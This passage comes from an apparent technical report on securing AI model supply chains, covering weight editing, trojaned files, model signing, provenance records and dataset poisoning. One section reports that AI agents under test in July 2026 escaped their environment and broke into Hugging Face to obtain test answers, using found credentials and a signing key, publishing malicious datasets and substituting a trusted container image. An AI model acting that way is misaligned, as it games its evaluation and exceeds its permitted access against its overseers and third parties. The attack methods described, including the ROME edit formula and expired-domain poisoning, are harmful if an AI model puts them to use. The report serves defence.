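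The editing method, ROME, changes one weight matrix *W* in a middle layer. Let *k* be the list of numbers that represents the chosen subject at that layer. The matrix turns it into *Wk*, from which later layers produce the true answer. The attacker computes another list, *v*, that would lead to the false answer, and replaces *W* with

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*c*ᵀ / (*c*·*k*).

Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*. For any other subject *m* with *c*·*m* = 0, the added term is zero and the output is unchanged. The attacker therefore chooses *c* to overlap as little as possible with other subjects. A test would detect the edit only if it included a question about the chosen subject, whereas comparing the file's hash with the original's would reveal it.

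None of the real cases above involved edited weights, but this is weak evidence that nobody uses them, because they are harder to detect. A scanner can recognise a Windows program attached to a model, but it has no comparable pattern to look for in a model whose weights were edited to give wrong answers about one subject.

### When somebody breaks into the hub

A user who gets the name right still relies on the hub to deliver the file the maker uploaded. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. They got in through datasets designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets and run commands while processing the data. They then gained full control of at least one production server.

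Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published days after the intrusion, reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. In a later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company said that the agents accessed five customer datasets connected with the test and affected no other models, datasets or packages.

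OpenAI's incident report describes no altered model either, but it lists data and code the agents wrote. They found 14 users' login credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. They published malicious datasets, copied rows from a private dataset into a public one, and repurposed a public dataset repository to store a private archive in five encrypted pieces. They also changed one of Hugging Face's private source-code repositories and proposed the change for adoption, which made an automated test system run their code. The proposal was closed without being adopted.

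noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says that the company's review found no unauthorised commits (saved changes to code) or branches. That fits OpenAI's account only if it means that none remained or reached users. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* words the finding more narrowly, as no unauthorised change that shipped, and warns that this does not mean the agents lacked write access.

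The agents added material to dataset repositories but probably did not alter any model that people download. They were trying to get answers to a test and had no reason to corrupt models. However, this finding rests largely on Hugging Face's own review. After the timeline appeared, noze noted that no outside forensic team had confirmed it.

Hugging Face shows a hash beside each large file, but an intruder who can replace the file may be able to replace the hash too. After a breach, users need a copy of the hash that the intruder could not reach, such as one they noted down months earlier. Hugging Face found that its own software packages matched their expected hashes, but that finding is only as reliable as the place where it kept those hashes. A signature also fails if the intruder obtains the signing key. According to noze, the agents found a key for signing login tokens among the secrets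 of Hugging Face's servers and from then on used it to make valid tokens.

### The software around the model

Importing a Python package runs its start-up code, so a compromised dependency can act before the model loads. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) lists three cases. In April 2026, two versions of lightning, a package for training models, stole credentials as soon as a program imported them. In March, attackers had hidden a credential stealer in another package, LiteLLM. The stealer ran whenever Python started, even if the program never used LiteLLM. In 2022, an attacker used "dependency confusion" to target torchtriton, a component of PyTorch. In this kind of attack, someone publishes a malicious package under the name of a genuine one that normally comes from another source, and the installer fetches the malicious one.

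A build server or internal software store gives an attacker similar reach. During the same July events, OpenAI's agents attacked the store from which OpenAI's test machines fetched container images. They exploited a flaw to store their own image under the name of a trusted one. Any machine that then fetched the image by name could have received and run their code, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. A machine that fetched the trusted image by its hash would have rejected the substitute.

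A model compiler, which turns a model into a program optimised for a particular chip, can also insert a backdoor. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this. The backdoor is not in the training data, weights or architecture, so inspecting them does not reveal it. Comparing the hashes of the original and compiled files does not help either, because honest compilation also changes the file. The user would need a second, independent compilation to compare with the first.

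The same problem affects ordinary format conversions. One of the November trojans came in a GGUF conversion of a Qwen model that someone had modified to remove its refusals. Even without the trojan, that file would not match anything Qwen's maker published.

In 2022, Bober-Irizar and colleagues hid a backdoor in a model's architecture. They added a path through the network that reacts to a certain pattern in an image and changes the result. The path contains no learned weights, so the backdoor remains even if the user retrains the model from scratch.

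### Changes in memory after loading

In October 2026 Stojaczyk and Tinoco published a laboratory demonstration of an attack that altered a model without changing its file. They work for Stealthium, which sells software for detecting such attacks. They loaded a small model into a GPU and asked it a question, then repeated this with a malicious library installed. When the program switched the model from training to answering, the library used ROME to rewrite weights directly in GPU memory. The model's answer to the same question then had a different meaning.

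The post's claim that there is "nothing to scan" is true of the model's file, but checking the hashes of all installed packages could expose the malicious library. The test model knew only a handful of questions and answers, but the demonstration supports a narrower point that also holds for large models. A correct hash shows what the program read from the disk, not what the GPU is using an hour later. Confidential computing would not prevent the tampering if the malicious library were part of the approved disk image.

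### What a hash comparison would show

The comparison in the last column uses a hash that the user obtained from the real maker through a channel the attacker does not control.

| Point of alteration | What changes | Evidence | Would the comparison show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | Added instructions that run on loading | Real attacks | Yes, unless the maker added them |
| Lookalike or reused account | The whole repository | Real attacks with lookalikes; demonstration with reused names | Yes |
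| Someone else's conversion | Attached malware, chat template | Real attack, November 2026 | No, because honest conversions differ too |
| Settings, template or code beside the weights | How the model receives text, or what else runs | Real attack on templates | Only if the hash covers these files |
| Weights edited before upload | One matrix or more | Demonstration, PoisonGPT | Yes |
| Breached hub | Any hosted file | No altered model found in July 2026 | Yes, but not with the hub's own hash |
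| Dependency | Code that runs beside the model | Real attacks | Not with the model's hash, only with the package's |
| Internal software store | The image behind a trusted name | Real substitution at OpenAI, no known use | Yes, with the image's hash |
| Compiler | The compiled program | Demonstration, ImpNet | No, because honest compilation changes the file too |
| Architecture | An extra path through the network | Demonstration | Only if someone added it after release and the hash covers the architecture |
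| GPU memory | Weights in use | Vendor's demonstration | No |

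## Signing models and checking the signature

Comparing hashes exposes many of these alterations, but the user needs a trustworthy hash for every new file. With digital signatures, the user learns only once which key or name the maker signs with, and can then check every model the maker releases, whichever site it came from.

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is an open format for such signatures. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published it in June 2025, two months after version 1.0 of a free library that signs and verifies models. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer led the work.

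### From a folder of files to one signature

A model usually consists of several files, and Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that one OMS signature covers them all, including the settings and the tokeniser. To sign a model, the library:

1. hashes every file in the model's folder, except those that belong to the version-control program Git;
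2. lists each file's path and hash in a manifest;
3. puts the manifest into a statement in a standard format called in-toto;
4. signs the statement and places it in an envelope together with the signature;
5. adds what a verifier will need, such as the public key or a certificate, and saves everything as one small file, normally called model.sig.

Signing does not change the model's files, so software that does not support signatures can still load them. To verify the model, the user's copy of the library checks that the signature matches the statement and comes from the expected signer. It then hashes the model's files again and compares the results with the manifest.

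Suppose a maker publishes a model as three weight files and a settings file, and somebody later changes one byte of the second weight file. (The hashes are invented and shortened.)

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the user's copy |
|---|---|---|
| weights-1.safetensors | 71ce | 71ce |
| weights-2.safetensors | a40b | 19f2 |
| weights-3.safetensors | 0d85 | 0d85 |
| config.json | e63c | e63c |

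The signature still matches the manifest because neither has changed, but verification fails because the second file no longer has the hash a40b. A tutorial in Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) deletes the settings file of a signed IBM model and runs the check again. The tool reports "Signature mismatch", which is slightly misleading because only the files had changed. The message also doesn't identify the missing file.

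An attacker could hide the change by writing 19f2 into the manifest, but then the signature would no longer match the manifest. They could sign the new manifest with their own key, and everything would match except the signer. Or they could delete model.sig, so that the model appears never to have been signed. Users are protected from the last two attacks only if they require a particular signer and reject unsigned models.

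Signing each file separately would be weaker, because an attacker could combine new weights with an old settings file that has its own valid signature. If the whole model were signed as a single block, a user who needed only one file would have to download the whole block to check it. Red Hat also argues against a single block, partly because the verifier would have to load all of it into memory, but this is doubtful because a hash function can read a file piece by piece.

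According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the library now has an option to ignore files that are in the folder but not in the manifest. This is useful for someone who keeps notes there, but it also lets an attacker add a malicious pickle file beside the signed safetensors weights without being detected.

### Hashing a very large model

Each step of SHA-256 needs the result of the one before, so extra processor cores cannot speed up the hashing of a single file. An early version of the library therefore cut files into one-gigabyte shards and hashed them in parallel. With 48 cores, a 140-gigabyte file takes three rounds, or about as long as hashing three gigabytes on one core. The manifest lists the hash of every shard, and the verifier has to cut the file in the same places.

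Version 1.1.1 of the library can hash whole files or shards. It also supports BLAKE3, a newer hash function that divides a file into small chunks internally and combines their hashes into one. This lets many cores hash a single file in parallel, and the manifest doesn't need to list shards.

In older figures from Sigstore, the open-source signing project that hosts the library, signing a 14-gigabyte model took 2.1 seconds and verifying it took 1.8. An eight-kilobyte model took 1 second to sign and 0.6 seconds to verify, so much of the time does not depend on size. Subtracting that fixed time gives a hashing speed of about 12 gigabytes per second, so hashing the 140-gigabyte model would take about 12 seconds. Sigstore's benchmark notes describe a single run on a machine with 48 virtual processors. The files were probably already in memory, because few disks can deliver 12 gigabytes per second.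 With a disk that reads two gigabytes per second, the check would take at least 70 seconds.

### Choosing a key

OMS does not prescribe how the maker gets a signing key. The simplest option is for the maker to generate a key pair, publish the public key and keep the private key secret. Anyone who copies the private key can sign anything as the maker, and this may go unnoticed. Keeping the key in a hardware device can prevent copying, but an intruder on the connected computer may still be able to use the device to sign.

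A company can also get a certificate for its key from a certificate authority, either a public one or its own. Users then need to trust only the authority, and the authority can revoke the certificate if a thief obtains the key. But an attacker could trick the authority into certifying the wrong key in the company's name. If the company issues the certificate to itself, called a self-signed certificate, no authority vouches for it, so users have to obtain it in some other secure way.

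Sigstore removes the need to guard a key for years, and the library uses it by default. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* and Red Hat's tutorial describe roughly this sequence:

1. The library generates a temporary key pair.
2. The maker logs in with an existing account, and the login provider issues a token that confirms who they are. Google, GitHub and Microsoft accounts work, as do the identities of some automated build services.
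3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the temporary public key to that identity. It is valid just long enough to sign one model.
4. The library signs the statement.
5. Sigstore's public transparency log, Rekor, records the signing, and the library adds proof of the entry to the signature file.

The user later tells the verifier which identity and which login provider to expect. The signature remains valid after the certificate expires, because the log entry shows that the maker signed before then.

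The proof is short even though the log is long. The log arranges the hashes of its entries in a tree and signs the hash at the top. With four entries, the top is

*r* = *H*(*H*(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂) ‖ *H*(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄)).

Proving that the third entry is in the log requires only *h*₄ and *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂). The verifier computes *h*₃ from the entry, combines it with these two hashes to get *r*, and compares *r* with the signed value. For a log with a billion entries, such a proof needs about 30 hashes. If the log's operator altered or removed an old entry, *r* would change, and anyone who had kept an earlier value could detect it.

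| What the attacker controls | What they can do | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| A private key the maker keeps | Sign any model as the maker, without a public trace | Users drop the key once they hear of the theft |
| The certificate authority | Get a certificate in the maker's name | Users stop trusting the authority |
| The maker's login account, with Sigstore | Sign any model as the maker | The log entry, if the maker notices it |
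| A temporary Sigstore key, days after the signing | Almost nothing, because the certificate has expired | Not needed |
| The login provider or Fulcio | Sign as any of their users | The log entries |
| The log alone | Hide entries or confirm a false signing time | Outsiders who keep and compare copies of the log |
| The system that trains or builds the model | Get an altered model signed automatically | No choice of key helps |

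An insider with access to the signing account can still sign a model in the company's name. Sigstore presents the log as a way to stop this, but the log only helps the company find out afterwards, and only if somebody reads it. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises makers to watch the log for entries under their own identity, but the project was still developing a tool for this in October 2025.

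A public log also reveals who signed something and when, which may bother a company working on an unannounced model. The library can use a private Sigstore installation instead, but outsiders then cannot check the log for suspicious entries.

### Who signs, and whether anyone checks

Some large suppliers now sign their models but mostly leave users to check the signatures. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that the company uses OMS to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, where signed models carry a badge. NIM, NVIDIA's software for downloading and running models, automatically compares the files with their checksums but does not check the signature. Users have to install the library and run that check separately. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes how the company also uses OMS to sign agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for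 AI agents.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a more convenient prototype from Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, in which authors upload models as usual and the hub signs them. Kaggle confirms the author's identity, obtains a short-lived certificate from Sigstore, and displays the result of its own signature check on the model's page. The case study calls this an integration in one place and an experiment in another, so it is unclear how many Kaggle models are signed.

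This convenience weakens the protection against a break-in at the hub. An intruder who controls Kaggle's systems could replace a model and have the hub sign the replacement as if its author had uploaded it. A signature made on arrival also can't show that the uploaded model is the one that came out of training. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends signing during training and checking the signature when the model reaches a hub, when somebody chooses it for an application, and when it becomes the starting point for another model.

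OpenSSF's July 2025 list of hubs using OMS did not include Hugging Face. Sigstore and Red Hat mentioned Hugging Face that year only as a possible integration. A maker can still upload model.sig there like any other file, but the user has to look for it and know how to use it.

A company can automate the check for its own staff. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that validates signed models on Kubernetes, so that engineers do not have to remember to do it. There seem to be no published figures on how many users verify signatures in any of these ways. The library was still labelled "alpha" in October 2025, six months after its makers announced its first stable release.

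### When the signature is valid and the model is still wrong

No default signer would make sense, so the library has none and users must specify the identity they expect. If they copy it from the model's page, an attacker who made the page can supply their own identity. Mithril Security's "EleuterAI" account, for instance, could have signed its edited model with a valid signature. OpenSSF writes that signing ends the guessing about whether a model came from Meta or a spoofed account, but users first have to know which identity Meta signs with.

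Users can make a similar mistake with automated signing. The identity of a build on GitHub includes the repository, the file that defines the build and the branch. A user who accepts any signature from the company's GitHub organisation would also accept one from a neglected test repository that an attacker has taken over.

An attacker can also deliver an old version. Suppose the first version of a model came with Python code that has a security flaw, and the maker fixed it in the second. Someone who controls a download site can keep serving the first version as "latest", with its original signature. Every hash matches and the signer is the expected one. The log shows when the model was signed, but that does not help a user who does not know about the second version.

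The maker could prevent this by also signing a short notice that names the current version and expires after a set time, such as a week. An attacker could then replay an old notice for a week at most. The Update Framework, a design for distributing software updates, works this way. OMS signatures have no such expiry date, so a hub or the user's own software would have to add one.

Withdrawing trust in a key is also slow. If a thief copies a maker's long-term key on 3 May and the maker notices on 20 June, the maker has to reach every user of the key. Older models are affected too, because the thief can put any date on a forged signature. Users can't tell an honest signature from April from a forged one, so it is safest to reject both until the maker signs again.

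Sigstore is better here because the log dates each signature independently, so users can go on trusting everything signed before 3 May. However, Sigstore deliberately keeps signatures verifiable after their certificates expire, so expiry does not cancel a bad signature. The same problem arises when a maker finds that a model it signed properly is harmful. Users then need a list of hashes to reject and software that regularly fetches it. A machine without an outside connection, like the ministry's, may not get the list for months.

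If a company verifies a model only after downloading it and then leaves it on a shared disk, anyone with access to the disk can alter it before the company next loads it. In the OpenSSF case study, Maruseac advises verifying a model every time it is used. A minute of hashing at each start is a short delay for a server that runs for weeks.

### Which algorithms the signatures rest on

Model signatures mostly use elliptic-curve cryptography. The library's example creates a key for a curve called P-256, and signing with a hardware device works only with P-256 and its larger relatives P-384 and P-521. The private key is a large number *d*, and the public key is

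*Q* = *dG*,

where *G* is a fixed point on the curve and *dG* means *G* added to itself *d* times. Shortcuts make it possible to compute *Q* in a few hundred steps. Going back from *Q* to *d* takes about 2¹²⁸ steps on P-256 with the best published method for ordinary computers, which is far out of reach. A large quantum computer could do it quickly, and could also break RSA, an older scheme based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. No such quantum computer exists yet.

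Hardware attestation has the same weakness. Intel's quoting enclave signs with P-256. AMD's SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs use P-384, and AMD's root certificate uses RSA. Someone who could compute private keys from public ones could forge attestation reports, as in TEE.fail, but without opening a server. The hashes in manifests and measurements are much safer, because known quantum methods weaken SHA-256 only moderately.

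Attackers can store encrypted data until they can break it, but a forged signature harms only people who still accept the old algorithm when forgery becomes possible. Makers can therefore wait longer to replace signature algorithms than encryption, unless the signature algorithm is built into long-lived equipment.

### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the NSA warned about discoveries by AI companies. Neither the warning nor the NSA's joint statement that day with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director names any affected algorithm. *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* (Sabin, 2026) notes that the NSA also did not identify the companies or say whether the discoveries go beyond those already public.

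P-256 and RSA may or may not be among the affected algorithms. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

On the same day, the NSA published guidance for operators of national security systems, the government's most sensitive networks. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA tells operators to find and remove several unapproved methods, some of them widely used to sign software. P-256 may well be one of the unapproved methods, since the NSA has long required the larger P-384 for these systems. But in the guidance the NSA does not describe the methods as broken or weakened, and it accepts larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

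The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the investor Nic Carter, who sees two possible reasons for the NSA's warning. Either a laboratory has found a faster way for ordinary computers to break today's algorithms, or the NSA is worried about a result that Anthropic published two days earlier. A faster method could threaten model signatures directly, but Carter offers no evidence that one exists.

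### Anthropic's result on lattices

Anthropic's result concerns the intended replacements, which are post-quantum algorithms approved by the American standards institute NIST and meant to withstand quantum computers. The NIST signature standard it relates to is ML-DSA, which relies on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-DSA's lattices are "structured", meaning they have extra algebraic regularity, which makes the scheme faster and its keys smaller.

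On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers with findings from an unreleased Claude model, including a quantum algorithm for some of these problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by independent cryptographers, gives its running time, leaving out less important factors, as

*n*^(poly(*k*) · log *n*),

where *n* is the size of each structured component, *k* is the number of components and poly(*k*) is some polynomial in *k*. If *k* stays fixed and *n* grows, the running time rises much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But ML-DSA keeps *n* at 256 and becomes stronger by increasing *k*, so the advantage does not appear in the versions people use. The group estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of ML-DSA this way. Previously known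 attacks would need vastly less computation, and they are already impractical.

The review group expects others to improve the algorithm soon, but nobody knows whether the improvements will matter at practical sizes. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in the underlying mathematics over the long run. Anthropic also found an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, in July (The Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*). In a footnote, the review group mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices. These attacks need only ordinary computers and build on a mathematical result from OpenAI, but the group does not estimate how much computation they would take in practice.

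The group still recommends continuing the move from elliptic curves to post-quantum methods, because a quantum computer could break today's public-key systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It also encourages combining schemes that rest on different mathematics.

Model makers could follow that advice by signing each manifest with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that relies only on hash functions, and asking users to check both signatures. An SLH-DSA signature takes up roughly 8 to 50 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for P-256. That size is a burden for a website that sends a signature with every connection, but it is negligible beside 140 gigabytes of weights. However, the description of version 1.1.1 of the library does not list any post-quantum scheme, so makers would first need new software.

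### The federal deadlines

The White House executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (22 June 2026) sets deadlines for the federal government's high-value and high-impact systems, excluding national security systems. They must use post-quantum methods for exchanging encryption keys by 31 December 2030 and for signatures by 31 December 2031. The order does not require the whole federal transition to be complete by 2030, although Otto describes it that way. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the budget office gives the remaining systems until 2035.

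National security systems have an earlier deadline, and new purchases for them must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. The executive order also calls for a rule that would require certain government contractors to meet NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. The order sets no deadline for a model hub or bank that does no such business with the government.

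The NSA wants operators to start the move to post-quantum algorithms with firmware signatures and the keys built into hardware, which may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. A server bought in 2027 could easily still be running in 2032. If its attestation depends on an elliptic curve that is no longer safe, the owner may have to replace the machine, whereas a model's maker can re-sign the same weights with a new algorithm in seconds.

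## Tracing datasets and training steps

A signature on a model's weights shows who signed the finished files, but not which data went into them or whether somebody interfered with the training. Inspecting the model may not reveal this either. Provenance records supply some of this information. In 2023 Google proposed that model makers adopt the provenance records that software companies already use, treating training as a "build" and the training data as one of its inputs.

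### One record

Suppose the bank from the first section fine-tunes its free model on loan records that a contractor has cleaned. The bank's training platform could then produce the following record. (The hashes are invented and shortened.)

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | The fine-tuned model, 5be1 |
| Type of claim | SLSA provenance, version 1 |
| Build type | The bank's standard fine-tuning job |
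| External parameters | The chosen base model, dataset and training settings |
| Resolved dependencies | Base model 9d20, dataset 46fa, training code b713 |
| Builder | The bank's training platform |
| Start and finish | 3 March, 09:10 to 17:45 |
| Signature | The platform's, over everything above |

The record's outer structure comes from in-toto, an open format for signed claims about files, which OMS also uses. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a verifier matches a file to its record purely by hash, so renaming the file makes no difference. If a record lists several kinds of hash for a file, one match is enough, so the verifier should ignore hashes made with old, weak functions.

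The other fields follow SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry standard for protecting software while it is being built. SLSA treats the external parameters as untrusted because whoever orders the training run chooses them, and it requires the verifier to check them. For example, the bank's auditor might reject a run with an unfamiliar setting. The auditor also needs a list of which key may sign for which platform. Without it, anyone could sign a record that lists the bank's platform as the builder.

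### From dataset to fine-tuned model

The contractor and the maker of the free model can produce records of their own. Because the output of one step is an input to the next, the hashes link the records into a chain:

| Who made the record | Inputs | Process | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Raw loan records 0c8e | Cleaning | Dataset 46fa |
| Model's maker | Web dataset e15b, training code 72d4 | Training | Base model 9d20 |
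| Bank | Base model 9d20, dataset 46fa, training code b713 | Fine-tuning | Bank's model 5be1 |

An auditor starts with the bank's model and looks up the record for 5be1, then the records for its inputs. If somebody swapped the contractor's dataset before training, the bank's record would contain a different hash, say d88c, and the auditor would find no record from the contractor with that output. If the model's maker never published a record, the chain ends at 9d20, and the auditor knows which base model the bank used but nothing about its training.

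If the web dataset e15b turns out to contain poisoned images, its users can also follow the chain forward to search for every model that descends from it. *From Model to Trust* (Maruseac, 2025) describes such searches as a goal, and they would combine signatures, provenance records and component lists. Google also expects provenance to show which models need retraining after someone finds a flaw in a training library.

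However, the list of dependencies may have gaps, because even SLSA's highest current build level requires only a "best effort" to make it complete. If the bank's training script downloads extra examples from a website during the run, the platform could omit them and still meet the standard. Such gaps matter more for models than for most programs, because data shapes nearly everything a model does.

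Engineers also disagree about where to record the base model. Some would list it among the fine-tuning run's dependencies, as in the example, while others would put it in a separate component list and keep the two models' provenance records independent. An auditor's software may have to check both places.

### SLSA's levels for a training run

SLSA's *Build* defines three levels above zero, which stands for no guarantees. They were written for ordinary software, but they carry over to training:

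| Level | Requirement | Applied to training | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | A provenance record exists | A script run by the team may write it, without a signature | Against mistakes only |
| L2 | A hosted platform creates and signs the record | The training platform signs, and users check the signature | Against changes after training |
| L3 | The platform is hardened | Runs cannot influence one another, and training code cannot reach the signing key | Against changes during training by insiders, other customers or people with stolen passwords |

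An L1 record is trivial to forge, so it is a declaration rather than evidence. Records at L2 and above are signed evidence, but they are only as reliable as the platform that signed them.

SLSA levels do not cover organisations that deliberately make malicious software, and an artefact's level does not depend on the levels of its dependencies. The bank could fine-tune its model on an L3 platform even though nobody knows how the base model was trained. A claim that "the model is L3" would therefore cover only the fine-tuning.

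Google said in 2023 that several commercial build services already supported SLSA, but it recommended them only for models trained without GPUs or its own TPU chips. Its experimental tools were also meant for smaller models. A company that trains a large model on thousands of GPUs has to build comparable controls into its own platform.

### Lists of components

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have extensions for AI that can list a model's datasets, software libraries and known limitations. Both can also record that one model was derived from another. In SPDX, the bank would mark its model as a "descendant" of the base model, and in CycloneDX it would enter the base model under "pedigree".

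Such a list is its author's declaration, and it may be incomplete even if the bank signs it. SLSA compares an SBOM to the label on a food package, and its own rules to the hygiene standards that make the label credible.

Government guidance has so far concentrated on documenting what goes into a model, judging by the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). The US agency CISA said in 2023 that software bills of materials (SBOMs) should include AI models and their dependencies, including data. G7 cybersecurity agencies supported the idea in a vision statement in 2025 and in guidelines in 2026. The US AI Risk Management Framework also stresses documenting a model's data and development.

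The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has worked with OpenSSF on putting information about a model's training into its signature. Maruseac and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the signature file could eventually include the sources of the training data, the hardware used and compliance details. That would stop a hub or a thief from altering these details unnoticed, but the details would still be the maker's own claims.

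### Datasets that change after publication

A hash such as e15b identifies a dataset only if the dataset is a fixed set of files. Many of the largest image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and distributing the images would be expensive and could breach privacy or copyright. Each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years after the curators looked at them. By then, some of the domain names have expired, and anybody can buy them and put other images at the old addresses.

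Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of each dataset an attacker could take over by buying expired domains, a form of what they call split-view poisoning. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups, made from two data centres in May and August 2022, failed to find it. They then checked whether a registrar was selling the name and at what price.

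| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | At least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | At least 0.12% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | At least 0.08% |
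| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | At least 0.61% |

These figures come from the paper's table, while its text gives a slightly higher range of 0.02 to 0.79 per cent. $60 a year would have bought 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

Carlini and colleagues trained an image model on a copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images. An attacker could have bought the web addresses hosting those images for $1,000 in total. The researchers left the captions alone, since an attacker cannot change those. The model misclassified a chosen image as intended in 60 per cent of attempts. When the aim was to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as indecent, the attack worked more than 90 per cent of the time.

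People were also still downloading the old lists. The researchers bought some of the expired domains, served no images from them and logged the requests. They identified more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs of earlier attacks of this kind on CC-3M or LAION-400M and found none.

### What a published hash can and cannot stop

The curators can prevent this attack by publishing a hash of each image beside its address. The downloading program hashes what it receives and discards anything that does not match. An attacker who buys the domain can then remove an image from the dataset but cannot replace it.

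To detect replaced images, a hash has to cover the image itself. LAION published hashes of the web addresses and captions with one of its collections, but these would still have matched if an attacker had replaced every image. Signing a list that has no image hashes proves that the addresses came from the curators, but not that the images at those addresses are unchanged.

Hashes help only if users check them. FaceScrub and PubFig, two face datasets, already included image hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one could verify them. Carlini and colleagues contacted dataset curators, and six datasets then added SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the traffic they saw. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

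One reason for reluctance may be the number of harmless images that fail the check. Websites resize, crop and recompress their pictures, and any such change alters the hash. The researchers had the original CC-3M images from 2018 and downloaded them again in 2023:

| CC-3M images | Number |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still online and unchanged | 1.1 million |

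A strict check would have thrown away 1.8 million of the 2.9 million surviving images, about 62 per cent, presumably almost all of them harmless. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of these images. But attackers can craft a poisoned image whose perceptual hash matches the original's, so Carlini and colleagues reject such hashes as a defence.

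A hash does not protect against content that was already bad when the curators collected it. Carlini and colleagues show this with Wikipedia, which publishes complete copies of its articles on a regular schedule. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but an attacker could predict when the copying program will reach an article and edit it just before. The researchers could predict this to within about 30 minutes in most cases. They estimate that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5 per cent of the English articles in a copy, ignoring limits on how fast one person can edit. If curators recorded the hash of that copy, a later version with the malicious text removed would fail the hash check.

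A delay works better here. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia hold each copy back and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50 to 90 per cent. Someone still has to recognise the edit as malicious, which is harder if the text looks acceptable to people but affects a model.

A model maker who has downloaded a web dataset can at least hash the files and enter that hash in the training record. The dataset's name alone may not identify the files, because two companies that both trained on "LAION-400M" may have used different images if they downloaded it a year apart.

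### Records signed by hardware

With SLSA, the training platform's operator could falsify the records. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, reduce this risk by running the training inside a TEE. A helper program, the attestation client, works alongside the training program:

1. It hashes every input and asks a verification service whether the hash and the input's history are as expected.
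2. It checks the CVM's attestation before the training starts.
3. During the run, it records the settings and the changes to the model.
4. At the end, it hashes the outputs and signs the whole record with a key generated inside the TEE.
5. It sends the record to a transparency log, a modified version of Sigstore's Rekor.

The record also includes the hash of each input's own record. In the bank's chain, only the dataset's hash links the dataset to the contractor's record, so a second record describing 46fa differently would match the hash equally well. Atlas would tie the bank's model to one particular record of how the contractor cleaned the data.

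Spoczynski and colleagues fine-tuned the older language model BERT and a model for ranking search results. Training took less than 8 per cent longer, mostly because writing the records took time. They call these tests preliminary. All three researchers work at Intel, whose TDX processors the prototype uses. The prototype did not attest GPUs, so its figures are of little use for estimating the overhead of training a large model. The newer PAL\*M does attest a GPU, and it also added little to fine-tuning time.

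Atlas assumes that the log and the verifiers are honest, and it excludes physical attacks and side channels. Excluding physical attacks is a serious limitation after TEE.fail, because someone with an extracted TDX key could sign a record of a training run that never took place. Atlas also cannot correct false inputs, such as loan records that the contractor planted before the first hash.

### When the recording system is compromised

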